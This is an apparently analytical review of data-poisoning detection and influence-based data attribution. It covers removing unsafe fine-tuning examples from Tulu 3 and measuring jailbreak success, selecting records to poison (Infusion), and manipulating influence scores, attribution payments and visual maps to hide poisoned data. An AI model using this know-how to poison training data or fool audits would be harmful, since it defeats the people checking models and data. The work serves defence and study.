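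The main results do not include a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, but we can roughly estimate one. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the method would catch about 47 percent of the insecure examples for Mistral and 10 percent for Qwen at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. In a dataset where only 1 percent of the examples were insecure, even for Mistral, only about 9 percent of the flagged examples would be insecure at that rate.

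Reddy and colleagues next applied the method to Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset. They removed the 20 percent of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe responses, trained new models on the rest, and attacked them with text designed to defeat their safety training.

| Model | Attack success, full dataset | After removal by a language-model judge | After removal by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
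| Qwen | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge rated each example's safety by its content and removed the worst 20 percent. The gradient method did better on all three models, and their performance on other tasks stayed about the same. This is evidence that the removed group contained examples that weakened safety, but precision and recall can't be calculated because nobody knows which of the roughly 188,000 removed examples those were.

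The removed examples often included arithmetic told as a story and programs that ended in error messages. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. Removing only the examples with error messages and retraining would test one of them.

### Finding the records worth altering

Influence scores can also help an attacker choose which clean records to change. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, used them to select 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and make small changes that raised the probability of a chosen wrong class for one test image. They ran 2,000 trials, using ten target classes for each of 200 test images.

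The probability of the target class rose in every trial, by an average of 23 percentage points. The share of trials in which the model predicted that class rose from 10 to 37 percent. It started at 10 percent because one of the ten target classes was usually the one the model already predicted. The prediction flipped to the target class in about 30 percent of the roughly 1,800 trials where the model did not already predict it.

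A comparison of selection methods is more relevant to a vulnerability table. Altering images at one end of the signed influence ranking worked much better than altering random images, images at the other end, or those with the largest absolute scores. This supports using influence to find records worth altering, as long as the table keeps the sign. Luo and colleagues' rewriting experiments gave similar evidence for language models, although random rewriting also did considerable damage.

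The attack was usually weak when Rosser and colleagues altered images for one network design and trained another on them, though it transferred better in one direction between the two designs than in the other. The main trials also retrained the model for only one pass through the data, and the effect generally shrank with longer retraining. An owner who trains a model from random parameters may therefore face less risk than these results suggest.

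For language, they used a small model with 8 million parameters and altered 100 of the last 64,000 stories in its training data, trying to make it predict one animal's name in place of another. The intended animal became more likely on average, but the model's top prediction changed to it at only about 0.1 percent of the relevant positions. Many of the altered stories were also visibly garbled, including one that began "Once upon a stern".

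### What views could add to the rankings

None of these experiments tested whether people find more poison with linked views. The following suggestions are inferences from the results.

Plotting score changes could help an analyst choose a threshold for Delta-Influence. Li and colleagues plot them for 125 poisoned and 49,875 clean images under several transformations. The poisoned images' scores drop under every transformation, while the clean images' scores vary. In a real investigation, the analyst wouldn't know which images were poisoned, but could select records whose scores drop under one transformation and see how their scores change under the others. A group whose scores drop consistently would be worth removing in a test.

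Filtering by label could shorten the list of flagged records. The defender knows which class the model wrongly predicts, and in attacks that change labels, every poisoned record has that label. In the BadNet test on CIFAR-100, Delta-Influence flagged about 340 poisoned images and 570 clean ones. If the clean images were spread evenly over the 100 classes, fewer than ten of them would remain after filtering. More would probably remain, because clean images of the predicted class also support the prediction and so are more likely to be flagged. A sortable table could do this filtering without any graphics.

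For the remaining images, thumbnails would show BadNet's patch but not the nearly invisible patterns of the other two attacks. A plot of the network's internal features might help with those. Peri and colleagues drew one whose horizontal axis runs between the centres of the target's class and the attacker's chosen class, and the planted images surrounded the target. This axis has a clear meaning, unlike the axes of a t-SNE plot. A defender who has found an affected image knows both classes, so they could draw the same plot.

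Peri and colleagues' neighbour rule also suggests using more neighbours in Ma and colleagues' local impact view, which used seven in the spam case. The attack on record 40 inserted 51 emails, so a planted email's seven neighbours could easily all be planted too, and it would appear to agree with its surroundings. Under the rule, k would have to exceed 102 for genuine emails to outnumber planted ones among the neighbours. A graph with that many links per record would be unreadable, but the tool could draw only the closest links and show the label mix for a large k as a ring or a table column.

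## Tests of the tools: when scores and pictures mislead

The planted-poison experiments assume the attacker cares only about the model's predictions. An attacker who expects an investigation may also want to change what the analyst sees. How much they can change it depends on whether they train the model, supply some of its data or only send it inputs.

### When the attacker trains the model

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, studied an attacker who controls training but leaves the training data, the test data and the calculation of the influence scores unaltered. The attacker delivers parameters slightly different from the best ones, chosen to change the scores while keeping test accuracy similar.

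The three-record regression shows why this can work. At the honest slope of 0.5, the record (5, 2) has the largest influence score, an estimated deletion effect of +0.083. If the trainer delivers a slope of 0.4 instead, the line passes exactly through (5, 2), so that record's gradient and score are both zero, and the innocent record (2, 2) ranks first at −0.08. The sum of squared errors rises only from 1.5 to 1.8.

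Yadav and colleagues wanted to raise influence scores, because some proposed schemes pay data suppliers according to influence. They ran photographs from three collections through a pretrained network and trained a logistic regression on the resulting features. For each collection they picked 50 training photographs at random and tried to move each one to the top of the influence ranking. When they allowed accuracy to fall by at most 3 percentage points, they succeeded with 64, 74 and 88 percent of the photographs in the three collections. With no limit they succeeded with 85 to 94 percent, and accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 points. Simply training more often on the chosen photograph never put it first.

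Records that already had extreme scores, high or low, were the easiest to move, and those are the records an analyst looks at. But Yadav and colleagues prove that in some datasets no logistic regression model can put a particular record near the top. The manipulated records also fell in the ranking when the researchers computed the scores with test images the attacker had not used, although many stayed within a longer list.

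A cruder version of the attack multiplies all the model's weights by a constant. Tripling the spam rule 2F − M − 1 gives 6F − 3M − 3, which puts every email in the same class, so accuracy doesn't change. But the spam probability of an email with F = 1 and M = 0 rises from 0.73 to 0.95. As a training record, this email is 2.7 times as influential with the wrong label as with the right one under the original rule, and 20 times as influential under the tripled rule. Yadav and colleagues fed rescaled models into a procedure that uses influence scores to make a new model fairer. The resulting gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions was up to 16 percentage points wider than without the attack, at similar accuracy.

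The tests covered only logistic regression and included no attempt to lower a record's score, which is what someone hiding poisoned records would want. The regression example suggests that lowering a score is possible.

One check is to add up the gradients of all the training records, which sum to zero at a true minimum. In the same example, the gradients at the slope of 0.4 are −0.6, −2.4 and 0. They add up to −3, so honest training to the minimum can't have produced this model. Yadav and colleagues propose a test of this kind, or a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The gradient test is weaker for a neural network, because honest developers often stop training before the gradient reaches zero.

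### When the attacker supplies data

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who updates a model periodically and pays the suppliers of influential records. For each validation example, the 100 training records with the highest scores earn equal payments. The attacker is a supplier who can choose which records to submit but can't set the model's parameters. The attacker also can't see those parameters, the scores or other suppliers' records, and may alter real records only slightly.

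In the shadow attack, the attacker knows what kind of data the developer uses and how the training works. The attacker can therefore build stand-in models and tune records to score highly on them. The outlier attack needs only the existing model's predictions. The attacker alters records, but not their labels, until the model becomes less sure of the correct answer. In the tests below, the attacker supplied about 1 percent of the training images.

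| Images and model | Scoring method | Share of payments, unaltered | With random noise | Shadow attack | Outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Influence function | 0.98% | 0.97% | 4.77% | 6.31% |
| MNIST, small neural network | TRAK | 1.12% | 1.17% | 4.67% | 6.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.25% | 2.13% | 1.76% |

Across the tests, the shadow attack raised the attacker's payment to between 206 and 456 percent of its level without the attack, and the outlier attack raised it to between 185 and 644 percent. The paper's abstract describes the payment as increasing "by" these amounts, but the figures are the new payment as a percentage of the old one, so the smallest increase was 85 percent. Random noise of the same strength made little difference on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it accounted for more than a third of the outlier attack's gain.

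#### Why unusual records score highly

The outlier attack works because a model usually fits unusual records poorly, and a poorly fitted record has a steep loss. The earlier training email has a spam probability of 0.98, so its influence score contains a factor of only 0.02. If the spammer rewords the email until its spam probability is 0.60, that factor grows 20-fold to 0.40, and the label is still correct. Retraining on the reworded email could in principle undo this, but Wang and colleagues prove that, for influence functions with a smooth loss and bounded gradients, altering one of n records and retraining shifts the scores only on the order of 1/n.

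An analyst who sorts by influence will find legitimate but unusual records near the top, such as messages from a customer who writes entirely in capitals. A spammer could also fill the top of the list with decoys. Memorization scores, which measure how much a record's presence in the training set helps the model predict that record, have a similar weakness. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) used only the model's outputs to craft images that scored highly.

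The exception, as in the leverage examples, is a record so extreme that it pulls the model towards itself and scores low. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe a simple class of poisoning attacks that would evade detectors based on ordinary influence scores but not those based on the rescaled version. The two scores differ only in the correction for leverage, so these attacks presumably rely on records with high leverage. The correction can be large, as with the record (50, 20) from the earlier regression example. Its raw score was 0.0012 and 1 minus its leverage is 0.002. Dividing the first by the second gives a rescaled score of 0.6, the true effect of deleting the record.

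#### Ranking suppliers instead of records

An analyst could try to avoid these problems by scoring whole sources of data. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation, or client, sends updates to a central server, which credits it with a Shapley-style average of the improvements its updates bring.

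One of ten clients was malicious, and it started in last place. It added a small batch of synthetic images to its data, mostly of classes it lacked, and tuned them so that its update resembled the shared model's recent progress. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, it rose to between second and seventh place. Clients that already ranked high gained little. A common defence, which discards the updates that differ most from the others, had precision and recall of at most 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for picking a client at random.

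Gao and colleagues say that the attack preserves accuracy, but the shared model's accuracy changed by −4.4 to +7.1 percentage points. Where it rose, the client may have earned part of its extra credit, because the synthetic images came from a generator already trained on similar images and could have added useful information.

### When a trained model draws the picture

Some software uses trained models to arrange data on the screen or to choose a chart. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Aided Visualizations*, Fujiwara, Kucher and colleagues (2024) looked for the points where an attacker could interfere. They start from a pipeline of seven processes, including preparing data, mapping it to a chart, responding to clicks and profiling users. They count each process, its inputs and its outputs as entry points.

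Visual tools are hard to defend because they display their models' outputs, and often the inputs too, so an attacker can learn from what they show. Their processes also feed into one another, so a small change early on can do more damage later. Human oversight helps less than usual because the person who should notice the error is looking at the corrupted picture.

The researchers attacked Parametric UMAP, a neural network that learns to place records on a two-dimensional map, and MultiVision, which recommends charts for a table of data.

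| Attack | What the attacker needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alter one feature of a record | A view of where their own inputs land on the map | The record moved into another group's cluster |
| Build a substitute for the map's network | Many inputs and their map positions | Records landed near a chosen spot and could cover a real cluster |
| Blank out one cell in a table | Partial knowledge of how MultiVision works | MultiVision treated a numerical column as categories and recommended useless charts |
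| Reorder the table's columns | Full access to MultiVision's model | The recommended charts changed completely |
| Add one record to data that passes through both systems | Many inputs and their map positions, and a copy of MultiVision's model | MultiVision recommended a less suitable chart of the map |

In the one-feature attack, the map showed wines of three varieties, 178 wines in all, with 13 features for each wine. The attacker made a tiny change to each feature in turn and found that changing the level of flavanoids, a group of chemical compounds, moved a wine's point the most. Raising that level step by step moved the point past all three clusters. Even when the level was far beyond that of any real wine, the point landed near a cluster and did not look like an outlier.

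Fujiwara and colleagues suspect that this happens because common neural networks are close to linear, so a single influential feature can push a point steadily in one direction. Since the map has only two dimensions, changing two features was enough to bring a point close to a chosen position. A defender could run the same sensitivity test and display histograms of the features that move points the most. The altered wine stood out immediately in a histogram of flavanoids, but nobody could check every histogram by eye if there were a thousand features.

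The two attacks on the map do not apply to ordinary t-SNE, which Ma and colleagues use for their scatterplot, or to ordinary UMAP. Those methods have no trained network for an attacker to probe or copy. They position all the records together through repeated small adjustments, and adding a record normally requires a new run. The attacks on MultiVision also don't apply to a tool with a fixed set of charts. Inserting training records will still affect a t-SNE map, because the layout depends on every record, but Fujiwara and colleagues did not test how precisely an attacker could control it.

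### Maps that mislead without an attacker

Any flat map of emails with 57 features must distort some of the distances between them. In 57 dimensions, 58 emails can all be equally far from one another, but on a screen at most three points can. Maps therefore contain false neighbours, which are close on the screen but have different features, and torn neighbourhoods, where similar emails appear far apart. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that methods like t-SNE aim to keep only the nearest neighbours together, and that t-SNE still separates some of them. The width of a gap between two clusters may therefore be a poor measure of how much their emails differ.

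Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the records onto the directions in which they vary most. A projection never increases the distance between two records, so PCA can make distant records look close but cannot push close records apart. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) finds that t-SNE and UMAP, unlike PCA, can change the topology of the data, such as by splitting one continuous group into pieces.

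t-SNE can miss real clusters as well as show false ones. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents several datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show. Changing the perplexity, a setting that controls roughly how many neighbours t-SNE is meant to keep close to each record, did not fix this.

t-SNE can also hide outliers. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* proves that a finished t-SNE map cannot show an extreme outlier as extreme, whatever the data. When the researchers added 1, 10 or 100 outliers to two ordinary clusters, t-SNE placed them in the clusters, while PCA showed them scattered far away. A planted email with extreme feature values could therefore look normal on Ma and colleagues' scatterplot.

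How much a map distorts can depend on the attack and on how the software places new points. Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, altered 9,276 CIFAR-10 photographs with three evasion methods and mapped the values from the network's last hidden layer. For each altered photograph on the map, they checked whether the nearest unaltered one belonged to the class the network predicted for the altered one. With t-SNE, the classes matched 86 percent of the time for the first method, 99 percent for the second and 21 percent for the third. With UMAP, they matched 86 percent of the time for the first method when the software arranged all the photographs together, but 16 percent when it arranged the unaltered ones first and added the altered ones afterwards.

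The 21 percent may result from the third method's very small changes rather than from the map. These changes probably leave many altered photographs just across the decision boundary, where their true nearest neighbours still belong to the old class. Steinberg and Munro also suspect a problem with their measure. Finding the nearest neighbours using the network's original 512 values would show whether the map is responsible.

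#### Checking a map against the features

An analyst can make the same comparison for any suspicious point by listing its k nearest records by features and its k nearest on the map, then counting how many appear in both lists. If k is 7 and the lists share five records, two of the point's neighbours on the map are false, and two of its true neighbours are missing from the map list. The features need sensible units, or one with large values, such as a count of capital letters, may dominate the distances.

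*t-viSNE* (2020), which presents a tool for inspecting t-SNE maps, describes a hypothetical analyst who notices a malignant tumour sample among benign ones and suspects a projection error. A plot of the original features shows that the samples are similar, so the map was right. The example shows how to check a map against the original features, but does not measure how often people reach the right answer this way.

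A useful second test is to repeat the projection with different random starting points and perplexities, because a group that appeared by chance is likely to break up. Software can automate some of this. *LambdaLens* (2026) cites GhostUMAP, which measures how unstable each point's position is, and scDEED, which checks for dubious placements in maps of single-cell data. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) cites ZADU, a Python library that evaluates how reliable a map is.

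### Putting bounds on a score

A tool could display a range beside each influence score to show how far the score could move if the training data changed by a limited amount. Li, Li and Chen (2025) calculate such ranges in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*. They measure the change in the data by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one dataset into another. If an attacker replaces 5 percent of the records, and each replacement is at a distance of 4 from the original, the Wasserstein distance between the old and new datasets is at most 0.2.

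Their method for neural networks builds on TRAK. It describes each record by a vector φ, the gradient of the model's output, and scores training record z for target t as follows:

score = φ(t)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z)

Here Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training set, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The range is:

score ± ε · 2 · √SI(t) · √SI(z) · R, where SI(z) = φ(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z)

ε is the largest change in the data that the range covers. SI is a record's self-influence, a form of leverage, and R is the largest √SI in the training set. Suppose two records have scores of 5 and 3, and the terms after ε equal 4 and 3. With ε = 0.1, the ranges are 4.6 to 5.4 and 2.7 to 3.3. These ranges do not overlap, so the method certifies the records' order. With ε = 0.5, the ranges are 3 to 7 and 1.5 to 4.5, which overlap, so the method can no longer certify the order.

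Li and colleagues' method measures each movement relative to how much the data vary in that direction. On CIFAR-10, it certified 68.7 percent of the ranking pairs. A version that used ordinary Euclidean distance certified none, because Q⁻¹ greatly magnifies movements in directions where the data hardly vary.

The comparison makes the new method look better than it should, because the new distance also changes which attacks ε covers. If the data has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a move of 0.01 counts as 0.01 in the first direction but as 1 in the second. Moving every record by 0.01 in the second direction therefore falls outside a guarantee with ε = 0.1, even though an attacker may find both moves equally easy.

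The guarantee also rests on a first-order approximation, so it is reliable only for small changes to the data. It takes the trained network and its gradients as fixed, and in the CIFAR-10 test the researchers had trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. For very unusual targets, the algorithm caps SI(t), which makes the range narrower than the theorem requires. The paper does not test the method against the attacks of Yadav and colleagues or Wang and colleagues. The method offers no protection from a dishonest trainer, because it takes the trained model as given. It might help more against the outlier attack, since records with high self-influence get wide ranges and an analyst would know not to trust their rank.

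Self-influence may be useful by itself. Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10 percent of the 50,000 training images. The fifth of the images with the highest self-influence contained 94.1 percent of the errors, and about 47 percent of the images in that fifth were mislabelled. If only 50 images were bad and the score had the same error rates, an analyst would have to look through about 5,900 images to find 47 of the 50.

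### Which checks are practical today

For a small filter like the one in the 2019 spam case, the best protection is to retrain the model instead of relying on anyone else's parameters. An analyst with the 400 training records can fit the logistic regression to its minimum in moments, which removes any tampering by the trainer. They can then compute rescaled influence scores, or exact leave-one-out effects, using recent emails that no outsider has seen. These steps don't remove decoys or masking, so the analyst should still delete suspicious groups together, retrain, and check whether the target's prediction recovers.

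The scatterplot takes less effort to check. Before acting on a cluster, the analyst should compare neighbours in the feature table, look at histograms of the cluster's features and run the projection again with other settings. A PCA plot beside the t-SNE map would help with outliers. These checks show whether a group is real, but a real group may still be harmless, such as a set of messages from a newsletter.

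An analyst who did not train a large neural network usually can't afford to retrain it, and existing certificates do not cover full retraining. The analyst can still use influence scores to decide which records to read first, but a low score from an untrusted trainer is no reason to clear a record.
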